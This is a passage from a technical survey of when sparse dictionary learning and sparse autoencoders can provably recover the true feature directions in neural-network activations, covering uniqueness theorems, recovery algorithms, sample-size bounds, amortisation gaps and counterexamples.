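of the true directions are among them, up to the error from noise. Here r is the number of supports that contain each feature, in a suitable collection of supports for which the data have enough vectors. For example, suppose that m = 16 and r = 2. A dictionary with 18 columns must contain at least 14 of the true directions, but one with 31 columns might contain only one, and with 32 the guarantee disappears. The theorem doesn't say which columns are the true ones.

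Another version of the theorem allows some competing codes to have more than k nonzero coefficients, provided the competing dictionary minimises the total number of nonzero coefficients over the whole dataset. The true codes must still be k-sparse, and this version requires more vectors per support.

### Which combinations of features must occur

Hillar and Sommer's proof uses every possible support, but natural data will never contain every combination of features. Garfinkle and Hillar showed that a much smaller collection of supports can be enough. They mainly require that, for each feature, the supports containing it share no other feature. They also assume that every feature belongs to the same number of supports in the collection.

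One such collection consists of every run of k consecutive features around a circle. With 16 features and k = 3, feature 3 is the only one shared by the supports {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5}. This collection needs 16 supports instead of all 560 possible supports of size 3. When k = 4, the 16 features can instead fill a 4 × 4 grid, with its rows and columns as the supports. Each feature is the only one shared by its row and column, so eight supports are enough.

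Using fewer supports doesn't reduce the number of vectors needed for each one, because B may still use any of the T supports. The pigeonhole argument therefore needs (k − 1)T + 1 vectors for every support in the collection. For the circle with k = 3, that is 16 × 1,121 = 17,936 vectors. This is far below 940,800, but for 4,096 features and k = 40 the total is still about 5 × 10¹⁰¹. In simulations with small collections, Garfinkle and Hillar found that recovery became almost certain with a small fraction of the number of vectors that guarantees it.

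Restricting which features can be active together can make a dictionary identifiable even when it fails the spark condition. One example has five perpendicular directions and a sixth, d₆ = d₁ + d₃ + d₅, with k = 2. The vector d₁ + d₃ equals d₆ − d₅, so it has two 2-sparse codes. But if the six features are arranged in a circle and only neighbours occur together, features 1 and 3 are never active together, and the theorem still guarantees recovery of all six directions. An analyst who has the dictionary but doesn't know which pairs occur still could not decide between the two codes for that vector.

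The last stage of the proof requires supports that share only one feature. The data determine subspaces, and the only way to isolate a line is to intersect them. If feature j is active whenever feature i is, every subspace that contains dᵢ also contains dⱼ, so their intersection contains the whole plane spanned by dᵢ and dⱼ rather than just the line along dᵢ.

A change of dictionary shows that the requirement is unavoidable. For any number c,

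zᵢdᵢ + zⱼdⱼ = zᵢ(dᵢ + cdⱼ) + (zⱼ − czᵢ)dⱼ

If feature j is active whenever feature i is, we can replace dᵢ with dᵢ + cdⱼ for any c and adjust j's coefficient to keep the activations the same. This never adds nonzero entries to the code, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer the original dictionary. For example, this applies when a feature occurs only with a broader one, as "dog" does with "animal".

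### What the theorems assume

The theorems assume that the true codes are k-sparse, apart from a small error, and that the analyst uses the right k. Setting k too high can destroy uniqueness. In the three-plane example, allowing three nonzero entries instead of two would let any three independent directions fit every vector.

The guarantees of full recovery also assume that the learned dictionary has exactly as many columns as the true one. If the learned dictionary has more, the available guarantees cover only some of the features.

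Finally, the supports must be diverse enough to separate every feature from the others. How often each combination occurs doesn't matter in principle, so two features can be strongly correlated and still be identifiable. They become unidentifiable when the combinations that would separate them never occur.

As a small counterexample, suppose three features have directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first two are always active together, with varying strengths, and the third is active only on its own. The data lie in the horizontal plane or on the vertical axis. A second dictionary has directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The vector (3, 1, 0) has the code (3, 1, 0) in the first dictionary and (2, 1, 0) in the second. Every other data vector also has a 2-sparse code in both, so even unlimited data would not distinguish the two dictionaries.

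Requiring nonnegative codes doesn't solve the problem. If all the true strengths are positive, the directions (1, −0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 1, 0) still give every vector on the plane a nonnegative code. Knowing more about the strengths could help, for instance that they are independent and non-Gaussian on the tokens where both features are active, but that goes beyond sparsity.

New combinations of features would make the dictionary unique. If features 1 and 3 sometimes occur together without feature 2, their plane meets the horizontal plane along (1, 0, 0), which fixes the first direction. The second direction could still be (c, 1, 0) for any c, because feature 2 never occurs without feature 1. The data determine all three directions only when features 2 and 3 also occur together without feature 1.

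## How much data is needed, and can an algorithm find the answer?

With 4,096 features and 40 active at a time, the uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries require about 10⁹⁸ activation vectors, because their proofs rely on identifying the subspace for every set of active features separately. If features switch on at random, a practical number of vectors is enough. Each feature then occurs in many different combinations, and an analyst can pool all the vectors that contain it, even if no set of active features occurs twice.

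### Square dictionaries

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, studied noiseless data and dictionaries with as many features, n, as dimensions. In their model, each feature is active on each vector with probability p, independently of everything else. The strengths of active features are symmetric around zero and rarely extreme, as in a Gaussian distribution. They proved that a constant times n log n vectors make the dictionary unique with high probability, for any p between 1/n and a fixed constant. For 768 features, n log n is about 5,100. By comparison, requiring 11 vectors for every possible set of 10 active features would take about 2 × 10²³ vectors.

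When p is close to 1/n, every method needs at least on the order of (1/p) log n vectors, because an analyst has to see each of the n features at least once to learn its direction.

The proof uses each feature's strengths across the dataset instead of treating one vector at a time. The N data vectors form the columns of a matrix X, and their codes form the columns of Z, so X = DZ. Each row of Z lists one feature's strengths in all N vectors. Because D is invertible, the rows of X span the same space as the rows of Z, so the code rows of any rival dictionary must be weighted sums of the true ones.

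Such sums are less sparse than the individual rows. If two features are each active on 10% of vectors, a weighted sum of their rows is nonzero on about 19%. Spielman and colleagues proved that, with enough vectors, every true row has at most (10/9)pN nonzero entries and every combination of two or more rows has at least (11/9)pN. The true rows are therefore the sparsest vectors in the row space, up to scaling.

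Independent features with these strengths are non-Gaussian, so Comon's theorem already implies that the dictionary is identifiable. But Comon's theorem assumes the exact distribution is known, whereas this one gives the exact dictionary from a finite sample.

### Searching the row space with ER-SpUD

Finding the sparsest vector in a space is hard in general. Spielman and colleagues' algorithm, ER-SpUD (Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries), replaces the number of nonzero entries with the sum of absolute values. It chooses a vector r and solves

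minimise |wᵀx₁| + … + |wᵀx_N| subject to wᵀr = 1

The constraint rules out w = 0, and the whole problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

The choice of r determines which feature the program recovers. Suppose r is a data vector with code c, and let v = Dᵀw be the weights that w puts on the true rows of Z. The constraint becomes cᵀv = 1. Under the random model, the objective is roughly proportional to |v₁| + … + |vₙ|, as long as few features are active. If c has strengths of 3 and 1, satisfying the constraint with the first feature alone gives a sum of 1/3, while using the second alone gives 1. The program therefore recovers the feature that is strongest in r.

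This fails if two features tie for strongest, as they do when all strengths are 1 or −1. A better version uses the sum of two data vectors as r. If the two vectors share exactly one feature, with the same sign, that feature's strength in the sum has magnitude 2 and the other active features have magnitude 1. After solving many such programs, the algorithm keeps the n sparsest linearly independent rows and computes the dictionary from them.

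The guarantee for this version needs about n² log² n vectors, or 26 million for n = 768 before any constant factor. It also requires the number of active features per vector to stay below a constant times √n. The objective is close to a sum of absolute weights only if r involves at most about 1/p features. A data vector has about pn active features, so pn can be at most about 1/p, which limits it to a constant times √n. This limit comes from the algorithm, since the uniqueness theorem also covers much denser codes. Once p exceeds a constant times √(log n / n), ER-SpUD with high probability recovers no rows, however many vectors it has.

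The bound on the number of vectors turned out to be easier to improve. Spielman and colleagues conjectured that n log n vectors would be enough for their algorithm, and Luh and Vu later proved that n log⁴ n are. Adamczak (2018), in *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm*, proved that n log n are enough if the algorithm uses every pair of data vectors instead of splitting the N vectors into N/2 pairs. That number is optimal up to a constant factor, but using every pair of 5,100 vectors means solving about 13 million linear programs instead of 2,550.

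Sun, Qu and Wright found a different algorithm that works even when a constant fraction of the features, up to half, are active, but it needs far more data. According to Adamczak, simulations suggest that it needs at least n² log n vectors even when the directions are perpendicular, and the proven guarantee requires many more.

### Minimising the volume of the dictionary

A 2023 theorem by Hu and Huang replaces the random model with a geometric condition on the codes. Their method considers all exact factorisations X = DZ in which each feature's absolute strengths sum to at most 1 over the dataset, and selects the dictionary whose columns span the smallest volume. For a square dictionary, this volume is the absolute value of the determinant.

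To see why this can work, scale the true codes so that each row of Z has absolute values summing to exactly 1. A rival has codes ΦZ and dictionary DΦ⁻¹ for some invertible matrix Φ, so its volume is the true volume divided by |det Φ|. Now suppose that, for every set of weights v, the weighted sum of the rows satisfies

|vᵀz₁| + … + |vᵀz_N| ≥ ‖v‖

with equality only if v has a single nonzero entry. Hu and Huang call such codes sufficiently scattered. Each row of Φ then has length at most 1, because otherwise the rival's strengths would exceed the limit. The determinant of a matrix is at most the product of its rows' lengths, so |det Φ| is at most 1. To reach 1, the rows of Φ must have length 1 and be perpendicular, and by the equality condition each must have a single nonzero entry. The smallest dictionary is therefore the true one, up to order and scaling.

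Take two features that are independently active on a share p of vectors, with Gaussian strengths. With unlimited data, the left side of the inequality is

p‖v‖ + (1 − p)(|v₁| + |v₂|)

For p = 0.1 and v = (0.6, 0.8), the left side is 1.36, which exceeds ‖v‖ = 1. If both features are always active, or if they share one switch, the left side equals ‖v‖ for every v. The condition then fails, which is correct because the directions are not identifiable in either case.

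*BLISS* (Poe, Tadipatri and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to systems that evolve in time, where each state is a linear function of the previous state plus the effect of unknown sparse inputs. If the analyst knows how one state leads to the next, subtracting the predicted part leaves an ordinary dictionary-learning problem. In simulations with 100-dimensional states and 25 inputs, recovery switched sharply from near-certain success to failure as the inputs became denser or the recordings shorter. Knowing the dynamics made success more likely. The main experiments used the true input matrix to set one of the algorithm's internal parameters, but the algorithm also converged, more slowly, with cruder settings.

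The theorem concerns the global minimum of a non-convex problem, so it doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will find it. As it stands, the theorem also can't cover overcomplete dictionaries, because their columns are linearly dependent and so their volume is always zero.

### Clustering vectors that share a feature

Searching the row space fails for overcomplete dictionaries too, because the n rows of X can't span all m rows of Z. Two groups independently found a way around this in 2013. One was Arora, Ge and Moitra, and the other was Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli, in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*.

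Their starting point is the inner product of two data vectors with codes z and z′, which is the sum of all the terms

zᵢz′ⱼ(dᵢᵀdⱼ)

If every active strength is 1 or −1, each feature the two vectors share adds 1 or −1 to their inner product. Pairs of different features add small amounts, because their directions overlap only slightly. A large inner product therefore suggests that the vectors share a feature.

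Agarwal and colleagues turn this into an algorithm:

1. Draw a graph with one node per data vector, and link two vectors if the absolute value of their inner product exceeds a threshold.
2. Pick a linked pair and collect all the vectors linked to both.
3. Split this collection into pairs, and accept it if more than 61 out of 64 of them are linked. If the original two vectors shared two features, many of the collected vectors would contain only one or the other, and too many pairs would be unlinked.
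4. Take the direction in which the accepted vectors vary most as the estimate of the shared feature's direction.
5. Repeat for the other linked pairs, discarding duplicates.

For m features in n dimensions, the guarantee requires that the overlap between any two feature directions be at most a constant divided by √n, and that the dictionary not stretch any vector too much. Each data vector must have exactly k active features, chosen uniformly at random, with mean-zero strengths that are neither tiny nor huge. The number of data vectors need only grow as m(log m + log n), which is about 61,000 for 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, before multiplying by a constant. The result is an approximate dictionary with bounded error. If all strengths are 1 or −1 and k is even smaller, a further step of sparse regression recovers the dictionary and the codes exactly.

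Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee requires a strict limit on k, the number of active features. They allow for the worst case, in which all k² small overlaps add up, so their limit grows only as n^(1/4), or about 5 for n = 768. With random signs, most of the overlaps cancel, and their total is typically about k/√n. Arora, Ge and Moitra's guarantee holds for nearly √n active features, or about 28, but needs on the order of m² vectors.

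With 40 active features and random directions in 768 dimensions, the overlaps add up to about 1.4 in a typical pair of vectors. This is more than a shared feature contributes, so the graph would contain many false links. Uniformly random supports are also unrealistic for language. If "dog" never occurs without "animal", any two vectors that share "dog" also share "animal", and the direction in which they vary most would be a mixture of the two.

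### Many more active features

*Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime* (Novikov and White, 2022) raised the limit on k from about √n to almost n. Its algorithm, SPORADIC, uses inner products as weights instead of comparing each one with a threshold. For a chosen vector y, it multiplies every data vector x by xᵀy and computes the covariance of the results. Vectors that share features with y get larger weights on average, so this covariance is largest in the k feature directions that make up y. Its top k eigenvectors approximately span the same subspace as those directions.

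The algorithm then intersects these subspaces to isolate single directions, as Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness proof does. It uses these rough directions to determine which features are active in each vector and with which sign, then averages the vectors accordingly. Enough data makes the final estimate as accurate as desired, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time. Earlier methods for overcomplete dictionaries with this many active features either took longer than polynomial time or left a constant error.

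The proof assumes that D has the restricted isometry property and spreads its columns evenly over all directions, that supports are random, that strengths are symmetric and bounded, and that there is no noise. It allows up to about n/log⁶ n active features and, in the hardest cases, needs up to n⁴ vectors, ignoring logarithmic factors. For n = 768, n/log⁶ n is about 0.009, which is below one active feature, so the result describes how the limit grows in very high dimensions and gives no guarantee for a particular language model.

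### Local minima of the ℓ1 objective

Researchers rarely use these specialised algorithms. Instead, they minimise an objective that combines reconstruction error with the sum of absolute coefficients (the ℓ1 norm), making small improvements step by step. This recovers the true dictionary only if the search ends there.

*Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009) distinguishes two properties a dictionary can have under such an objective. It is locally identifiable if it is a local minimum, so that every small change raises the objective. It is globally identifiable if no other dictionary gives as low a value, apart from reorderings and sign changes of its elements. Both properties depend on the objective as well as the data, whereas uniqueness in Comon's theorem and in Hillar and Sommer's does not depend on an objective.

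A small example shows why sparse codes produce a local minimum. Let the true directions be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and tilt the first towards the second by a small angle ε. To reproduce the data, the second coefficient must change from z₂ to about z₂ − εz₁. Where z₂ was zero, its absolute value rises by ε|z₁|. Where z₂ was active, its absolute value rises or falls by the same amount depending on the signs, and with random signs these changes cancel on average. The total absolute value of the coefficients therefore rises in proportion to how often the second feature is off. If z₁ and z₂ always had the same sign and usually occurred together, the total would fall.

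For square dictionaries (m directions in m dimensions) without noise, Gribonval and Schnass proved that a constant times m log m vectors are enough to make the true dictionary a local minimum with high probability. They assumed that features are active independently with probability p and have Gaussian strengths, so some vectors may be far from sparse. With plenty of data, each direction's total overlap with the others, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared inner products with them, must be below 1 − p. For 768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest total overlap is about 1, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The condition is only sufficient, and Gribonval and Schnass suspected that the largest overlap between any two directions would be a better measure.

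Jenatton, Gribonval and Bach (2012), in *Local stability and robustness of sparse dictionary learning*, extended the analysis to noisy data and overcomplete dictionaries. Their objective has the same two terms as a basic SAE's loss, but it uses the best code for each vector instead of an encoder's output. The local minimum is now only near the true dictionary, within a distance that depends on the coherence, the noise and the number of vectors. The proof requires on the order of nm³ vectors.

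That theorem also requires that k times the coherence times the largest factor by which D can stretch a vector be small. For 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions and k = 40, this product is at least about 3, even with the lowest possible coherence. Jenatton and colleagues' simulations suggest that the bounds are too pessimistic, since the error depended much less on coherence than the theorem predicts.

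These results don't rule out other local minima, where a search could stop. Gribonval and Schnass found hardly any in two-dimensional experiments when the codes were sparse enough, and hoped to prove the same for higher dimensions. In simulations by Jenatton and colleagues, searches from random starting points did as well as searches that started at the true dictionary. This is encouraging, but the simulations covered only synthetic data with low coherence.

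Even a perfect optimiser can return the wrong dictionary, because the true one may not be the global minimum of the ℓ1 objective. *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (2019) gives an example with a square dictionary in which the true dictionary is a local minimum but another dictionary has a lower objective value. The paper therefore studies when the true dictionary is the only sharp local minimum, meaning the only one around which the objective rises at least in proportion to the distance from it.

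### A lower limit for every method

The guarantees so far give sufficient numbers of vectors. In *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning*, Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2015) asked how many are necessary when the data contain Gaussian noise. They measure the squared error summed over all m feature directions and take the worst case over dictionaries close to a known one. Their bound holds for every method, even one with unlimited computing time and full knowledge of the code and noise distributions.

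For sparse codes with uniformly random supports and a dictionary with the restricted isometry property, the expected total error is at least about

m² / (1600 · SNR · N)

once n and N are large. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the average squared length of Dz divided by that of the noise.

A rough calculation shows where the m² comes from. Each feature is active in about Nk/m of the vectors. Even with all the codes known, averaging that many noisy copies would leave a squared error of about m/(SNR · N) in each direction. Summing over m directions gives m²/(SNR · N).

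To prove the bound, Jung and colleagues construct many different dictionaries that generate very similar data. An accurate method could tell which dictionary produced a sample, but an inequality from information theory limits how often any method can guess correctly. They also show that the scaling is achievable in a special case. When the directions are close to the coordinate axes, all strengths are 1 or −1, and the noise is moderate, a simple method of rounding and averaging comes close to the bound.

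The quadratic growth applies to the total error. Keeping the average error per direction fixed requires N to grow only in proportion to m. This fits with Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee, which assumes no noise and needs about m log m vectors for a fixed error in each direction.

### A classical algorithm on model embeddings

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026) conclude from this bound in *DB-KSVD* that learning more features requires quadratically more data, and that features must stand out sufficiently from the noise. They used the bound to motivate a faster version of KSVD, a 2006 dictionary learning algorithm that alternates between two steps. It first holds the dictionary fixed and builds each code greedily, adding one direction at a time. It then updates each direction to fit what the other directions leave unexplained in the vectors that use it. DB-KSVD does this in parallel batches,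 which cut the time for one run from an estimated 30 days or more to about 8 minutes.

DB-KSVD was tested on 2.6 million activation vectors from each of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with 4,096 or 16,384 directions and k between 20 and 80. On Gemma with 4,096 directions, it beat the standard ReLU SAE on nearly all six benchmark measures and was competitive with newer SAEs, except on how well a language model could explain the features. Results on image models were also close. On DINOv2-B with k = 32, DB-KSVD explained more of the variance than the SAE (81.7% against 79.4%), but the SAE predicted image classes from a single feature more accurately (93.2% against 89.3%).

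Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different methods may score alike because both are close to the theoretical limits. Jung and colleagues' bound gives little support for this. Taken as a literal count, m² would be 16.8 million vectors for the smaller dictionary, more than the experiment used. But with 2.6 million vectors and as much noise as signal, the bound only rules out an average squared error per direction below about one millionth, so a dictionary could be far from both the truth and this limit.

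The benchmark scores can't settle the matter either, because they don't measure the distance to a true dictionary, and two different dictionaries can score alike. The experiment does show that an SAE's simple encoder didn't put it at a clear disadvantage on these measures.

The learned dictionaries also had high coherence, especially for small k. Some pairs of directions were almost identical, which makes the codes unstable. Learning the dictionary in nested groups, a technique borrowed from Matryoshka SAEs, reduced coherence and made the features easier to explain, but slightly worsened two other measures.

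### The guarantees side by side

The sample sizes below omit constant factors. Most of the results assume noiseless data, but those of Arora, Ge and Moitra, of Jenatton and colleagues, and of Jung and colleagues allow noise.

| Result | Dictionary | Codes | Vectors | What is recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues, uniqueness | Square | Independent features, each active with probability between 1/n and a constant | n log n | Exact dictionary and codes, but no efficient algorithm |
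| Spielman and colleagues, ER-SpUD | Square | Independent features, up to about √n active | n² log² n | Exact dictionary and codes |
| Adamczak | Square | Same as for ER-SpUD | n log n | Exact dictionary and codes, with many more linear programs |
| Hu and Huang | No more columns than dimensions | Sufficiently scattered | Enough to meet the scattering condition | Exact dictionary and codes at the global minimum |
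| Agarwal and colleagues | Overcomplete, low coherence | Random supports, k up to about n^(1/4) | m(log m + log n) | Approximate dictionary, exact in a special case |
| Arora, Ge and Moitra | Overcomplete, low coherence | Random supports, k up to nearly √n | m² | Approximate dictionary |
| Novikov and White | Overcomplete, restricted isometry | Random supports, k up to about n/log⁶ n | Up to n⁴, ignoring logarithms | Dictionary to any accuracy with enough data, exact supports and signs |
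| Gribonval and Schnass | Square, low coherence | Independent features with Gaussian strengths | m log m | A local minimum at the true dictionary |
| Jenatton and colleagues | Overcomplete, very low coherence | Random supports, small k | nm³ | A local minimum near the true dictionary |
| Jung and colleagues | Restricted isometry | Random supports | At least m²/SNR for a small total error | A limit on every method, not a recovery guarantee |

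## Do these guarantees carry over to sparse autoencoders?

The theorems on sparse dictionaries concern the best sparse codes, however hard they are to find, whereas an SAE uses whatever codes its one-step encoder produces. Training fits the dictionary to the encoder's codes, so the encoder's limits also limit the dictionary.

SAEs depart from the theorems' assumptions in two other ways. Most allow only nonnegative coefficients, so a feature that can point both ways needs two columns, d and −d, which gives the dictionary the highest possible coherence. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson et al.) cites earlier findings that trained SAEs often contain such pairs. SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly. For the language model Pythia-160M, the TopK SAEs in that paper left an average squared error of 0.166 on vectors scaled to length one, so a typical error was about 40% of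 the vector's length.

### The amortisation gap

Fix a dictionary D, and let Q(z; x) be the loss of the code z for the vector x, such as its reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty. A sparse solver minimises Q separately for every x. An SAE instead learns one function f that it applies to all vectors, which statisticians call amortised inference because the cost of training is spread over every later use. The amortisation gap is the average amount by which the encoder's codes fall short of the best ones:

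E[Q(f(x); x) − min Q(z; x)]

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough to return the best codes and training gets it to do so.

An encoder can miss a feature even when the sparse code is unique. With the three colour directions, 120 degrees apart, suppose a vector combines red at strength 0.4 and green at strength 0.2. No other nonnegative code with at most two nonzero entries gives the same vector. An encoder that takes the vector's inner product with each direction and sets negative results to zero returns 0.3 for red and zero for the other two colours. It misses green because red contributes −0.2 to green's inner product, which cancels green's own 0.2.

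A different encoder matrix could fix this vector, but none can fix them all. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that such an encoder can't recover every k-sparse code exactly if k is at least 2 and there are more features than dimensions. A short version of the argument uses the matrix A = WD, where W is the encoder matrix. Before the cutoff, the encoder's value for feature i is

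Aᵢ₁z₁ + … + Aᵢₘzₘ + cᵢ

While feature i is active, the value for i must equal its strength zᵢ. If feature j is also active and its strength changes, the value for i must stay the same, so Aᵢⱼ = 0. The same holds for every pair, so all off-diagonal entries of A are zero. The diagonal entries must be 1 so that each value changes by the same amount as its feature's strength. A must therefore be the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m. But A = WD has rank at most n, because it passes through n dimensions, so this is impossible when m is larger than n. The argument also covers TopK SAEs, since TopK doesn't alter the coefficients it keeps.

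This is a worst-case result about exact recovery. O'Neill and colleagues note that it doesn't conflict with earlier theorems in which a one-layer encoder, started close to the true dictionary, finds the right support with high probability when codes are random. A rough calculation suggests how large the errors are when 40 of 4,096 features are active at strength one, their directions are random in 768 dimensions, and the encoder uses those same directions. Overlaps shift each feature's value by about √(40/768) = 0.23. The encoder still gets most of the support right, but the weakest active feature typically scores about 0.5, below the highest-scoring inactive one at about 0.8.

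### Better encoders on synthetic data and GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between true and recovered coefficients. When they trained encoders directly on the true coefficients, one with a hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's encoder. This test involved no dictionary learning, so the difference came from the encoder.

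In the realistic case, where the codes and the dictionary are both unknown, sparse coding (which optimises each code separately) beat the other methods by more than 10% on the codes. Both sparse coding and the encoder with a hidden layer beat the SAE by about 10% on the dictionary. A weak encoder therefore led to worse feature directions as well as worse codes. When the codes were known, the SAE's disadvantage was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

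The evidence from a real model is less clear. O'Neill and colleagues trained an SAE, an encoder with a hidden layer, and sparse coding on GPT-2 Small activations from 406 million tokens, each with 16,896 directions. The encoder with a hidden layer had a lower error than the SAE (0.055 against 0.061) with fewer active features (31 against 36), and its features were easier for a language model to explain. Sparse coding had the highest error, 0.070, and its features were no easier to explain than the SAE's. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to an implementation they had not optimised for this scale. They left TopK SAEs to future work. The experiment therefore supports more flexible encoders, but it doesn't show that a sparse solver finds better codes for real activations.

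Some researchers prefer simple encoders because a powerful one might detect features that the network doesn't use. O'Neill and colleagues consider simple encoders too restrictive, since many layers of computation produce the activations. Better explanations of the features can't resolve this disagreement, because they don't show whether the network uses those features.

### Recovery when features almost never occur together

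The proof of the amortisation gap needs two features to be active at once. If only red is active, the inner products with the three colour directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the cutoff returns the correct code.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a recovery theorem on this case. The theorem requires that features are independent, identically distributed and nonnegative, that the encoder matrix is the transpose of the dictionary, and that no two true directions have a positive inner product. The training loss is the reconstruction error alone. As the probability that a feature is inactive approaches 1, nearly every nonzero vector contains a single feature. The true dictionary then minimises the loss and gives the correct codes, provided the SAE has at least as many directions as there are features.

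The condition on inner products is hard to meet because at most 2n directions in n dimensions can avoid positive inner products with one another. For n = 768 the limit is 1,536, so a layer with 4,096 features can't satisfy the condition. The paper's synthetic test, with 200 features in 20 dimensions, also exceeds the limit, which is 40 in that case. Cui and colleagues point out that recovery is still possible with some positive inner products if the SAE uses TopK or a higher threshold.

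They also state that the solution is unique when the SAE has exactly as many directions as there are features, but this needs a further assumption. Suppose four features point right, left, up and down in a plane. An SAE whose four directions are rotated 45 degrees from these reconstructs every vector in the plane exactly, because each vector is a nonnegative combination of two neighbouring directions at right angles. This SAE has zero loss but has found none of the features. A sparsity penalty would rule it out, because its codes for single features have a larger sum than those of an SAE with the correct directions. TopK with k = 1 would also rule it out.

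Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reach the opposite conclusion about uniqueness, and illustrate it with four directions that an SAE fails to recover despite almost zero loss. They replace the true loss with an approximate one that counts only inputs with a single active feature:

M₁‖d₁ − D̂σ(Wd₁)‖² + … + Mₘ‖dₘ − D̂σ(Wdₘ)‖²

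Here D̂ is the learned dictionary, σ is the cutoff, and Mⱼ is the probability that only feature j is active times its average squared strength. The approximate loss is zero exactly when the SAE reconstructs every feature that occurs alone. If the SAE has more directions than there are features, it can do this in many ways, some of which use none of the true directions.

If each feature is active with probability p, the approximation is off by at most C(mp)², where C is the largest squared reconstruction error on any input. The theorem requires mp to be at most 1, so on average no more than one of the m features can be active at a time. It also implicitly requires features to occur roughly independently. Two features that always occur together are never active alone, so they would drop out of the approximate loss.

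Tang and colleagues also describe solutions where training might stall. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE unit responds equally to both and decodes to (½, ½), while a second unit never activates. Small changes to the encoder alone can't reduce the approximate loss, and neither can any change to the dictionary alone. They prove that similar solutions exist for many ways of grouping features into shared units. These solutions are called partial minima, and they need not be local minima when the encoder and dictionary change together, as they do in SAE training.

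Their experiments go beyond the theory. The main benchmark has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, each active 1% of the time, so about ten are active at once. The choice of cutoff mattered a great deal. With 16,000 directions, far more than it needed, a TopK SAE still recovered 85% of the features to within a cosine similarity of 0.95. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none. Their best matches averaged 0.21 and 0.24, not far above the roughly 0.15 expected from random directions.

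Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that pulls some of the SAE's directions towards features the analyst already knows. On the benchmark, it raised TopK's recovery of the other features from 85% to 88%. But the method requires knowledge of some true features, which activations alone don't provide.

Another option is to change the training algorithm. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* proves that one such algorithm, which adapts the encoder's biases during training, recovers all the true features under the paper's statistical model. This result is compatible with the amortisation gap, because an SAE can have the right dictionary without returning the exact code for every input.

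### Shrinking, vanishing and reweighting

Cui and colleagues describe two errors that occur when several features are active. In one example, the feature directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the true code is (0.5, 1.0, 0.8). The second and third features mostly cancel, so the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2) and the encoder returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second feature, which was the strongest, has shrunk below the first, and the third has vanished.

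No method could have avoided this error, because the true code isn't sparse enough for the dictionary. The returned code reproduces the vector exactly with fewer active features than the true one, so even a perfect sparse solver would return it.

Their other example uses three directions at 120 degrees with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the encoder returns (0.3, 0, 0). The true code again can't be recovered, but a solver would find (0.4, 0.2, 0), which reproduces the vector exactly. The encoder's code doesn't, so in this example the SAE has an amortisation gap as well as lost information.

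Cui and colleagues state that the true dictionary minimises the reconstruction loss at any level of sparsity if overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons. This can't hold for a triangle if the SAE has four or more directions. Directions pointing right, left, up and down would reconstruct every vector in the plane exactly, while the true triangle leaves an error whenever two features are active, so the wrong dictionary would have the lower loss.

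As a remedy, they weight the reconstruction error of each activation dimension. If r is the difference between the true and recovered codes, the ordinary SAE loss exceeds the squared error in the codes by the average of

rᵀ(DᵀD − I)r

when the encoder and dictionary are correct. With weights on the diagonal of a matrix Γ, DᵀD becomes DᵀΓ²D. Smaller weights on dimensions that mix many features reduce the interference terms. No choice of weights can remove the difference for every r, since DᵀΓ²D has rank at most n and the identity has rank m.

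On synthetic data with many active features, the weighted SAE recovered the true codes more accurately than the ordinary one. In all 12 layers of Pythia-160M, weighting raised the score for how well a language model could explain the features, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Those scores don't measure how close the features are to the true ones.

### One dictionary, several codes

Even a perfect encoder can't settle the codes if the dictionary allows several equally good ones. The theorem by Nelson and colleagues on stable dictionaries with undetermined codes rests on an explicit construction. The first k columns are perpendicular axes e₁, …, eₖ. Two more columns lie in the plane of the last two axes, in the directions

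eₖ₋₁ + κeₖ and κeₖ₋₁ + eₖ

for some κ between 0 and 1. All remaining columns also lie in the space spanned by the k axes. An encoder can therefore describe any reconstruction with the k axes, or replace the last two axes with the two extra columns. Both options are continuous, use at most k features and have the same error. For k = 2 and κ = ½, the vector (1, 1) is the sum of the two axes, and also two thirds of the sum of (1, ½) and (½, 1).

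The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist but doesn't show that SAEs learn them. With k = 40, the construction places all 4,096 columns in a 40-dimensional space, so it could only reconstruct activations that nearly lie in that space. By contrast, a random dictionary in 768 dimensions has unique exact codes for k = 40.

But a local version of the problem needs only three columns. A demonstration posted on a forum in 2024 used directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ = f₂ − αf₁, for which

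f₁ + f₂ = (1 + α)f₁ + f₃

Both sides have two active features and give the same vector. In a public SAE for Gemma 2 with about 16,000 features, three columns approximately satisfied this relation with α = 0.01. The automatically generated labels for one pair both referred only to symbols, while the other pair included a feature labelled as expressing inability. With such a small α, f₂ and f₃ point in nearly the same direction, so unreliable labels may explain part of this conflict. A penalty on the sum of coefficients would favour the left side, but a TopK SAE has no such penalty.

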